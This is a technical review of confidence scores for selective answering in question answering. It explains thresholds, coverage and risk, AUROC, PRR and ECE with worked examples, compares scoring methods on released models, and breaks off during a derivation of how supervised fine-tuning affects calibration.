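# Confidence estimation for selective answering in question answering, and how fine-tuning affects it

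## Selective answering and how a confidence score is judged

In selective answering, a question-answering system answers some questions and abstains on the rest. For each question, it produces an answer and a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system gives its answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, add that the system should abstain when it would get the question wrong, even if another system or a person could answer it.

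*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) gives a language model's answers to the question "Does lightning ever strike twice in the same place?" before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered that it can, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it answered that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with a score of 0.70. A system with a threshold of 0.55 would withhold the correct answer and give the false one.

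A single question can illustrate what to measure after fine-tuning, but not what fine-tuning does in general. Fine-tuning may change the accuracy of the answers. It may also change discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It may also raise or lower the scores themselves, and so change their calibration, which is the agreement between stated probability and observed accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Accuracy, discrimination or calibration can improve while another of the three gets worse.

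Language models are trained in several stages. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that objective but applies it to target answers, so that each token of the target becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning has no target answer. The model generates an answer, a reward function scores it, and the update makes its tokens more probable if the reward was better than expected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measuring both against a reference copy of the model. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) write out the objective for each stage in *Know When You're Wrong* and note that nearly all modern language models end with reinforcement learning. The "before" model in a before-and-after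 experiment may therefore be a base model or one that has already been through all these stages.

### When to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1−t) points, and silence earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has the expected score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when p > t. So the system should answer when the probability of being right exceeds t, and otherwise stay silent.

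*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this scoring rule and its value of t in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. Setting t = 0 gives the usual right-or-wrong grading, where mistakes carry no penalty and guessing is never worse than not answering. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey use this grading.

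The rule dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow published it for classifiers that may decline to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his version: if the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c for declining, the classifier should predict a class only when its probability exceeds 1−c. Setting c = 1−t makes this the same rule. The classifier only has to determine whether the probability is above the threshold. When c = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both exceed 0.8.

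Chow's formulation requires a penalty for leaving a question unanswered, which often nobody can set. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) therefore compares it with two others. An operator can fix the largest tolerable share of wrong answers and answer as many questions as that allows, or fix the share of questions to answer and make as few mistakes as possible. The paper proves that the same strategy solves all three problems. It accepts inputs whose risk of error is below a cut-off, rejects those above it, and accepts those exactly at the cut-off with a set probability. Only the position of the cut-off differs between the problems. The score does not have to be a probability, since any number that puts the inputs in the same order as their true risk will do.

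For a fixed set of answers, the order of the scores determines how well selective answering can work. The level of the scores matters when someone sets the threshold to t directly from the rule, without testing it on answers of known correctness. A score with a meaningless scale can still work well, but someone has to choose the threshold using labelled examples, and choose it again if retraining shifts the scores.

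### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the answers given. Write s for the score of an answer, y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong, and τ for the threshold. With N questions,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{s_i\ge\tau\},\qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i (1-y_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i\ge\tau\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i\ge\tau\}}.$$

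The table lists ten example answers from most to least confident. The right-hand columns show the result of setting the threshold just below each answer's score.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | right | 10% | 0 |
| .90 | right | 20% | 0 |
| .85 | wrong | 30% | 1/3 |
| .80 | right | 40% | 1/4 |
| .70 | right | 50% | 1/5 |
| .60 | right | 60% | 1/6 |
| .50 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 |
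| .40 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| .30 | wrong | 90% | 1/3 |
| .20 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

A threshold of 0.55 keeps six of the ten answers, a coverage of 60%. One of the six is wrong, compared with four of the ten without a filter. Under the scoring rule with t = 0.55, a wrong answer loses 1.22 points, so the six answers score 3.78 points in total, while all ten would score 1.11. A stricter threshold can increase the risk. Raising it to 0.82 leaves three answers and doubles the risk to 1/3, because the wrong answer with confidence 0.85 remains. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so this one cancels the points from the three right answers above the threshold.

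One of the six answers given is wrong, so the error rate is 1/6 among the answers given (the selective risk) and 1/10 among all ten questions asked. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the second rate generalized risk and argue for averaging it when comparing systems over many thresholds. Averaging selective risk instead (the usual "area under the risk-coverage curve") puts too much weight on the few mistakes made with the highest confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that conformal abstention, a statistical method for setting thresholds, guarantees a limit on the error rate over all questions, not on the rate among the answers a user receives.

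### AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With n₊ right and n₋ wrong answers, and ties counting half,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{s_i>s_j\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i=s_j\}\Big).$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answers at .95 and .90 score higher than all four wrong ones. Those at .80, .70 and .60 each score higher than three, and the one at .40 scores higher than two. The right answer therefore scores higher in 8 + 9 + 2 = 19 pairs, so AUROC is 19/24 = 0.79. The name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic", comes from an equivalent definition, which *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives. In that definition, AUROC is the area under a curve that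 plots the share of right answers that pass each threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it. At a threshold of 0.55, these shares are 5/6 and 1/4.

A system with an AUROC of 0.79 may still have to discard many valid answers to reach a low error rate. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a system with an AUROC of 0.71 must discard 52% of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. The loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. As long as AUROC is below 1, no threshold completely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited decision models with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96 and still found 6 errors among the 819 Portuguese answers that one system returned with a confidence of 0.97 or more.

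AUROC also has limits, because it averages over the whole ranking and does not show where the mistakes are. Suppose a second system also gets four of ten answers wrong, but its mistakes rank 4th, 6th, 9th and 10th by confidence. Its AUROC is 19/24, the same as for the system in the table. At 30% coverage the second system makes no mistakes, while the one in the table gets 1 in 3 wrong. At 60% coverage the second system makes two mistakes, while the one in the table makes one. Anyone who already knows the working coverage should look at the risk at that coverage.

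AUROC also does not measure accuracy, as Traub and colleagues stress. Fine-tuning usually aims to improve accuracy, so a fall in AUROC does not by itself prove that the system has become worse to use. Suppose training raises a model from six right answers in ten to nine, and the one remaining mistake ranks fifth by confidence. The mistake outranks five of the nine right answers, so AUROC is 4/9 = 0.44, which is worse than chance. Yet at 60% coverage the model still gives 1 wrong answer in 6, as it did before training, and at full coverage it gives 1 in 10 instead of 4 in 10.

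### PRR

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from what a user would see. Reject the least confident answers first and record the average quality of those that remain. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) writes this out: if q is the quality of an answer, and the answers stand in order from most to least confident, then keeping only the first m answers gives an average quality Q of

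$$Q_m=\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_m}{m},\qquad \text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{random}}},$$

where each A is the area under the curve of Q, plotted against the share of answers rejected, for one way of ordering them: by the score, at random, or by true quality. A PRR of 1 means the score orders the answers as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

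For the ten answers, the remaining accuracy after 0, 1, 2, … 9 rejections averages 0.778. The ideal order, which rejects all four wrong answers first, averages 0.887, and random rejection stays at 0.6. PRR is therefore 0.178/0.287 = 0.62. Unlike AUROC, PRR allows q to be any number. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses PRR for translation and summarisation, where an answer can be partly good. In question answering, q can be the overlap between the words of an answer and the reference.

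PRR's drawback is that several versions share the name. At the right end of the curve, quality is computed from only one or two answers and can look artificially high, so *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50% rejection. Averaging only the points up to 50% lowers the score of the ten example answers from 0.62 to 0.60. The original version, from *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), replaces each rejected answer with a correct one and tracks the errors left in the whole set. Random rejection then produces a falling line instead of a flat one, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes. The ten answers score 7/12 = 0.58 this way. With right-or-wrong grading, this version always equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Scores also depend on smaller choices, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination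 Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) has to specify the grid of rejection rates, the treatment of ties, and the quality of an empty set, which it sets to one.

PRR values from different papers are not safely comparable, though changes in PRR within one paper are. Like AUROC, PRR is insensitive to the level of the scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measures PRR and calls the result "calibration", but PRR measures discrimination.

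### ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with the level. Sort the answers into B groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin b, with n_b answers, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|.$$

Grouping the ten answers into pairs, from most to least confident, gives five bins. The first pair, at 0.95 and 0.90, has a mean confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.075. The other gaps are 0.325, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.25, so ECE, the average gap, is 0.21. With two bins of five, the more confident half has a mean confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half has 0.4 for both. ECE drops to 0.02 for the same answers because, within the wider bins, overconfidence in some answers cancels underconfidence in others.

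Using only ten answers exaggerates the effect. It shrinks as each bin gets more answers, but the choice of bins still matters. Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen bins of equal width. When most scores are close to 1, as often happens, equal-width bins put nearly all the answers into one or two bins.

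### Why one measure cannot stand in for the other

Replacing every confidence c in the table with 0.9 + c/10 gives scores from 0.92 to 0.995. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC is still 19/24 and PRR also stays the same. ECE with two bins rises from 0.02 to 0.36, because the average confidence is now 96% while only 60% of the answers are correct. All ten answers now pass the threshold of 0.55, so the selective risk returns to 2/5. Raising the threshold to 0.955 selects the same answers as before.

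Any rescaling that preserves order has these properties, because AUROC depends only on which of two scores is larger. For this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for confidences that a model states in words, which are often poorly scaled. Rescaling can also correct level errors fairly easily. Temperature scaling, for instance, divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that this corrected the overall calibration of every version of one model it audited. When a confidence comes from a single yes-or-no question, temperature scaling does not change the ranking, so it cannot correct a poor ranking.

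A model can also be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If it reports 0.6 for each of the ten answers, and 60% are right, ECE is 0. But all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so AUROC is 0.5. A threshold can then release only all of the answers or none, and the only way to answer some of the questions is to pick them at random. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this case and reports calibration and discrimination measures together. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives an example with one right and one wrong answer. Scoring both 0.5 gives perfect calibration but no discrimination, while two high scores, with the right answer's higher, give perfect discrimination but far too much confidence. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and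 correctness, depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a change in it does not show which of them changed.

Overconfidence worsens the ranking of answers when it affects some kinds of question and not others. If all the scores are too high by the same rule, the order doesn't change. Kamath and colleagues trained a model on one set of reading-comprehension questions and tested it on an equal mixture of that set and an unfamiliar one. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar half, so wrong answers there outranked right answers from the familiar half. The system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy when it used the model's own probabilities as the score. A small separate classifier, trained to predict the model's mistakes on a mixture of familiar questions and a different set of unfamiliar ones, raised that to 56% by reordering the same answers. The best possible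 order of those answers would have reached 75%.

### Scores that run backwards

Dispersion scores measure doubt, so using them as confidence scores requires reversing their sign. The usual example is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it concentrates on one. The variance among repeated answers also rises with doubt. Kamath and colleagues negate the variance, and Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, uses one minus the normalised entropy.

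Reversing the sign turns every pair that the score had in the right order into a wrong one, and the other way round, while ties stay ties. Hence

$$\text{AUROC}(-s)=1-\text{AUROC}(s).$$

Higher entropy means lower confidence, so an AUROC of 0.33 for entropy is an AUROC of 0.67 for confidence. This reversal is easy to miss in a table with many scores side by side. *Confident in a Confidence Score* lists AUROC values for the small model BART on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The value for token entropy falls from 0.454 after one pass over the training data to 0.330 after full fine-tuning, and a down arrow marks this as a deterioration. Converted to confidence, the values rise from 0.546 to 0.670, a clear improvement.

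The paper's appendix explains that entropy runs in the opposite direction from probability, so the PRR values for paired scores mirror each other. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, fine-tuning BART changed the PRR of average token probability by +0.626 and that of average token entropy by −0.638. Both changes reflect the same gain in ranking. The sign of a score therefore needs checking before an AUROC below 0.5 or a negative PRR is used to judge the model. Such a value means that the score ranks wrong answers above right ones only if higher scores are supposed to indicate more confidence.

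## Measurements on released models

The simplest way to study confidence scores is to take a model as its developer released it, ask it questions with known answers, and compute several scores for each answer. These measurements show how well each kind of score works before anyone trains the model further.

### Computing the scores

Suppose a model is asked which chemical element has the symbol W. The right answer is tungsten, also called wolfram. The model writes "Tungsten" as two tokens, "Tung" with probability 0.5 and "sten" with probability 0.98. The other candidates for the first token are "Wolf", with probability 0.3, and "Titan", with 0.2.

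Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, here 0.49. Longer answers tend to get lower products because they have more factors, so many studies use the average log-probability instead:

$$\bar{\ell}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. For "Tungsten" this is −0.36. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take the exponential of the average, which gives a number between 0 and 1, here 0.70. The order of the answers stays the same.

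Token entropy, a dispersion score, also takes the alternatives into account. At each position it is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\log p(v\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. The first position has an entropy of 1.03. If a single alternative takes the remaining 0.02 at the second position, the entropy there is 0.10, and the average is 0.56.

Both scores understate the model's confidence in its answer. The model assigns a combined probability of 0.8 to the two correct names, but only 0.5 to the first token of "Tungsten". Token scores do not separate uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about the wording.

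*Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) tries to solve this with beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers in parallel and returns a list of complete ones, 100 in the paper's experiments. Its ratio score divides the probability of the top answer by that of the k-th, with k chosen on validation questions. If a model splits nearly all the probability between "Tungsten" and "Wolfram", the ratio is still high when k is 100, because the hundredth answer has almost no probability. The paper's tail-thinness score normalises the probabilities so that they sum to 1, then adds up their squares. It equals 1 if one answer has all the probability, and 0.01 if 100 answers share it equally.

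On SQuAD, tail thinness correlated more strongly with answer quality than average token probability did, at .493 against .391 for BART and .582 against .577 for Flan-T5, another small model. Flores and colleagues had fine-tuned both models first, so these results do not describe the models as released. Their table lists absolute values of the correlations, so it does not show which were negative.

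Agreement scores need only the text of the answers. The system randomly samples several answers to the same question, and the score is the share of samples that match the answer being scored. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives 20 samples as an example. Suppose ten samples contain "Tungsten" five times, "Wolfram" three times and "Titanium" twice. "Tungsten" scores 0.5 with exact matching and 0.8 with matching by meaning, because wolfram is another name for tungsten.

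Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, builds this grouping into an entropy. It adds up the probability p(c) of all the samples in each group c of answers with the same meaning, and computes

$$SE=-\sum_{c}p(c)\,\log p(c).$$

The ten samples form two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Using these shares as p(c) gives a semantic entropy of 0.50. Treating the three wordings as different answers would give 1.03. A second model usually does the grouping by predicting whether one text entails another, and two answers belong together if each entails the other. Farquhar and colleagues published a version in *Nature* in 2024, and the method is now a standard baseline. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also describes scores that replace the groups with a table of similarities between all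 pairs of samples. One of these, Deg, depends on the average similarity. Another, EigV, works as a soft count of the different meanings.

Semantic entropy is computed for a question rather than a particular answer, so the score would still be 0.50 if the model had finally answered "Titanium". Tao and colleagues left it out of their comparison for this reason and because of the compute it requires.

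A self-evaluation score comes from a second call to the same model. The prompt contains the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The system then reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and computes

$$c=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}.$$

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 as P(True), a name many papers still use. Their version used the unnormalised probability, and they found, as Xie and colleagues recount, that calibration improved considerably when the prompt included more worked examples. Implementations differ slightly. Xie and colleagues look only at the 20 most probable tokens and count a missing "Yes" as zero, while Phalod adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and of "False". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) suggests that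 when a question has many right answers, scores from a second call should be less affected than scores from the first, because the second call judges one answer on its own.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) is an early paper that compares such statements with the probability of the answer and the probability of the word "True". In a typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own answer and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. With other prompts, the model gives the answer and the number together, or several candidate answers with a number for each. Alternatively, the model can answer in its usual style, and a second model rates the hedging, such as "probably" or "might".

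A probe estimates confidence from a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model produces a token. Researchers collect activations for many answers already marked right or wrong, then train a small classifier to predict which are right. The probability it gives that a new answer is right is the confidence score. SAPLMA, a common probe tested in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), uses the final layer. In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) trained a larger classifier on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and found that using only the 16th layer preserved accuracy and reduced delay. Fine-tuning alters the activations, so a probe trained earlier may stop working.

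### Cost and access

| Score | Extra calls to the model | Access | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | none | probabilities of the answer's tokens | no |
| Token entropy | none | probabilities of all possible tokens | no |
| Beam-search scores | none, but a search with up to 100 candidates | token probabilities and control of the search | some, to choose settings |
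| Agreement | one per sample | text | no |
| Semantic entropy | one per sample, plus a model to compare meanings | text, or text and token probabilities | no |
| Self-evaluation | one, for a single token | probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | no |
| Stated confidence | none or one | text | no |
| Probe | none | activations | yes |

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts the calls each method needs, including the one that produces the answer. Stated confidence takes 1 call, self-evaluation 2, and semantic entropy 6 with five samples or 11 with ten. The calls also differ in length, since self-evaluation produces one token while each sample is a complete answer. Sampling therefore takes a lot of compute for models that reason at length before answering.

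Access to the model often determines the choice of method before quality is considered. Wang and Zhang point out that many commercial models return only text, which leaves agreement, the count-based form of semantic entropy, and stated confidence. Probes need the model's weights or a service that exposes its activations. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) sorts seven existing methods by the access they need, and all those that use activations also need training.

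### Five open models on seven tasks

Xie and colleagues measured five open models from three families on seven tasks. Four tasks have a fixed set of labels: yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA), news topics (AG News) and sentence endings (HellaSwag). For these, the confidence score is the probability of the chosen label. The other three have free answers: school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) with and without retrieved documents. For these, the score comes from self-evaluation. The table gives the averages over all seven tasks and the results for TriviaQA without documents.

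| Model | Mean accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | .806 | .163 | 54.2% | .829 | .255 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.4% | .810 | .116 | 73.0% | .859 | .181 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.1% | .749 | .256 | 53.4% | .775 | .411 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.7% | .786 | .159 | 72.0% | .814 | .231 |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3% | .792 | .111 | 60.5% | .748 | .315 |

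All five models discriminate well above chance, with average AUROCs from 0.749 to 0.810. Calibration is much worse, with average ECEs from 0.111 to 0.256. Xie and colleagues found that, across models, confidence stays close to zero where accuracy is low and jumps to nearly one once accuracy passes a certain point. Few scores fall in between, so moving the threshold through the middle of the scale changes little.

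The averages combine scores from label probabilities with scores from self-evaluation, so GLM-4-9B's average is misleading for someone choosing a model for open questions. Its average ECE is the lowest of the five models because its label probabilities are accurate, with an ECE of at most 0.086 on each of the four labelled tasks. On TriviaQA, where the score comes from self-evaluation, its ECE is 0.315 and its AUROC is the lowest of the five.

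The same table shows that accuracy and discrimination need not rise together. Qwen3-30B is seven percentage points more accurate than Qwen3-4B on average, but its AUROC is higher by only 0.004.

Xie and colleagues also tested raw probabilities, without normalising over the allowed answers. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.01 on one question, with the rest on line breaks and other irrelevant tokens. On another question, it gives "Yes" 0.50 and "No" 0.40. The raw probability of "Yes" ranks the second answer higher. Normalising gives 0.97 and 0.56, which reverses the order and better reflects how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" on each question.

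For Gemma-3-4B on BoolQ, normalising raised AUROC from .457, slightly worse than chance, to .788. The model's average AUROC over the seven tasks rose from .538 to .748, while that of GLM-4-9B rose only from .791 to .792. Across the 35 combinations of model and task, AUROC rose in 29, stayed the same in one and fell in five, although Xie and colleagues call the improvement consistent. The largest fall was for Qwen3-30B on BoolQ, from .796 to .778.

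Fine-tuning on answers in a fixed format can move probability from irrelevant tokens to the allowed ones. A raw score could then improve a great deal even if the model's preference between the allowed answers had not changed.

### When a model checks its own answer

A second call to the model is worthwhile only if it gives a better confidence score than the probabilities from the first. Phalod tested this in May 2026 with five small open models on two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about misconceptions). The model's answer was the option whose text had the highest average token log-probability. The first baseline, LL-AVG, is that option's probability after a softmax over the options' scores. The second, LL-SUM, uses the sum of the token log-probabilities instead of the average, so it sometimes picks a different answer. For self-verification,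 the same model judged the LL-AVG answer, and the score was the probability of "True" against "False".

The table shows AUROC with the default wording of the verification prompt.

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: self-verification | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | .555 | .886 | .753 | .593 | .667 | .742 |
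| Qwen-1.5B | .557 | .765 | .693 | .611 | .548 | .634 |
| Phi-2 | .547 | .759 | .693 | .590 | .608 | .659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | .484 | .525 | .537 | .562 | .363 | .503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | .511 | .463 | .533 | .614 | .494 | .578 |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification worked well for Phi-2 and the two Qwen models. With Qwen-7B, self-verification gave an error rate of 12.1% at 50% coverage, compared with 36.2% for LL-AVG. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions with self-verification and less than 1% with LL-AVG.

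The gain looks smaller when compared with LL-SUM, which needs no second call. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, LL-SUM allowed 33% coverage at the same error rate. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 23.5%, slightly better than self-verification's 27.1%. LL-SUM also picks its own answers, so its advantage there may come partly from accuracy rather than ranking.

On TruthfulQA, LL-SUM outperformed self-verification for all five models. Only Qwen-7B showed a clear gain over LL-AVG. TinyLlama's self-verification score ranked wrong answers above right ones in 64% of pairs, so using it as a filter would do harm. Rewording the question to ask Qwen-1.5B to audit the answer raised its AUROC from .548 to .620.

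Self-verification works better on ARC-Challenge than on questions about misconceptions. Phalod's interpretation is that a model may detect a fragile chain of reasoning but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. However, the two sets of questions differ in many other ways.

The poor results for TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model may have a simpler explanation. Both answered only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that cannot find the answer in this test probably cannot check it either. The DeepSeek model also learned from a model that reasons in writing before it answers, but its probabilities were measured without any written reasoning. Its result may therefore be a poor guide to how it would check itself in normal use.

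### Comparing the families of scores

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods and found that the best choice depended on the task and on how the model generated its answer. In their TriviaQA results, where models answered without reasoning first, the best method also depended on the model. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B |
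|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | .676 | .847 | .618 |
| Average token log-probability | .710 | .821 | .628 |
| Average token entropy | .694 | .825 | .581 |
| Semantic entropy | .699 | .753 | .769 |
| Similarity among samples (Deg) | .699 | .757 | .814 |
| Self-evaluation | .650 | .858 | .523 |
| Stated confidence | .577 | .731 | .604 |

Self-evaluation is the best of these scores for Qwen3-4B and the worst for Llama-3.2-1B, where it is hardly better than chance. The similarity score is the best for Llama-3.2-1B but ten points behind self-evaluation for Qwen3-4B. Ou and colleagues conclude that Deg and EigV consistently outperform other methods. These two methods have the best averages across the study's models and seven measures of quality, but for Qwen3-4B on these questions, they require many extra samples and rank answers less accurately than self-evaluation.

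Ou and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to how well a model can assess itself. Self-evaluation and stated confidence both worked better on the Qwen3 models than on the Llama 3.2 models, and better on larger models within each family.

The results for Qwen3-4B also show that a confidence score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Self-evaluation has a higher AUROC than stated confidence (.858 against .731), but its ECE is also higher, and therefore worse (.535 against .201). Self-evaluation with a suitable threshold would be better for choosing which questions to answer, while stated confidence would be safer to show to a user.

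In a larger survey, Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only text on four models and four sets of questions. Again, no method was best everywhere, though methods that compare candidate answers and methods that combine several signals usually did well. For questions about audio recordings, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy and self-evaluation were generally better than token entropy, though the ranking varied between models and datasets.

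Tao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of released models, testing 80 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They measured confidence by token probability, by a number the model stated, and by the model's hedging words, which a separate model rated. The hedging words gave the best discrimination and calibration overall. This result calls for some caution because the token probabilities were averaged over the whole response, including some brief reasoning, so the tokens of the answer itself may have little effect on the score.

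Another is an artefact that Tao and colleagues found themselves. Small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of doubt. The rating model tended to mark these responses as very uncertain, and many were also wrong, which raised AUROC. In these cases the score was detecting badly formed responses, which is useful for filtering but is not evidence that the small models could estimate their own reliability.

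There is much less evidence on the strongest recent models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions. Confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of .937 for Sonnet and .956 for DeepSeek, while the answer's agreement with three further samples reached only .790 and .765. Three samples allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie. All three samples also repeated the wrong answer in two of Sonnet's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine.

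With eight errors, moving a single wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.125, so these figures are too uncertain to rank the methods. The study provides better evidence about how stable the scores are. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked again for the probability of correctness in different words. The change in wording alone moved the scores of 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8.

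Meyer and colleagues also found that automatic grading had marked several right answers as wrong, for example "Hazell" where the reference was "James Hazell". Correcting these labels and dropping one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and because a strong model makes few real mistakes, a handful of faulty labels can largely determine the result. They checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right would have gone uncorrected.

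### Why released models do not reveal causes

Comparisons between released models can suggest that training affects confidence, but they cannot isolate the effect of one training stage. Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B are similar in size but differ by 0.42 in AUROC when they check their own answers on ARC-Challenge. They also differ in their original training data, later training and accuracy. Any of these differences could account for the gap, as could a prompt that happens to suit one model better.

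Comparing two releases of the same model removes some of these differences. Tao and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 at several sizes. The post-trained versions had higher AUROC and lower ECE with all three kinds of score, and Tao and colleagues conclude that post-training improves confidence estimates. But post-training included both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so either could have caused the improvement, or one could have made the estimates worse while the other improved them by more.

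The measurement may also favour the later versions. Tao and colleagues excluded responses that did not follow the required format. A base model is not trained to follow instructions, so more of its responses were probably excluded, and those that remain may not be typical. When asked to state its confidence, a base model may also continue the text with a plausible number without treating the prompt as a question about its own answer.

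Developers rarely publish every intermediate version of a model or all of its training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training with one stage left out. They can instead train copies of a released model in different ways, as Xie and colleagues later did with Qwen3-4B.

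## What theory predicts about training and confidence

Xie and colleagues argue, based on the objective of each training stage, that supervised fine-tuning should give calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO should produce overconfidence.

### The maximum-likelihood argument

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over questions x and their target answers y, where π is the probability that the model assigns. If P is the distribution that the target answers come from, then

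$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi).$$

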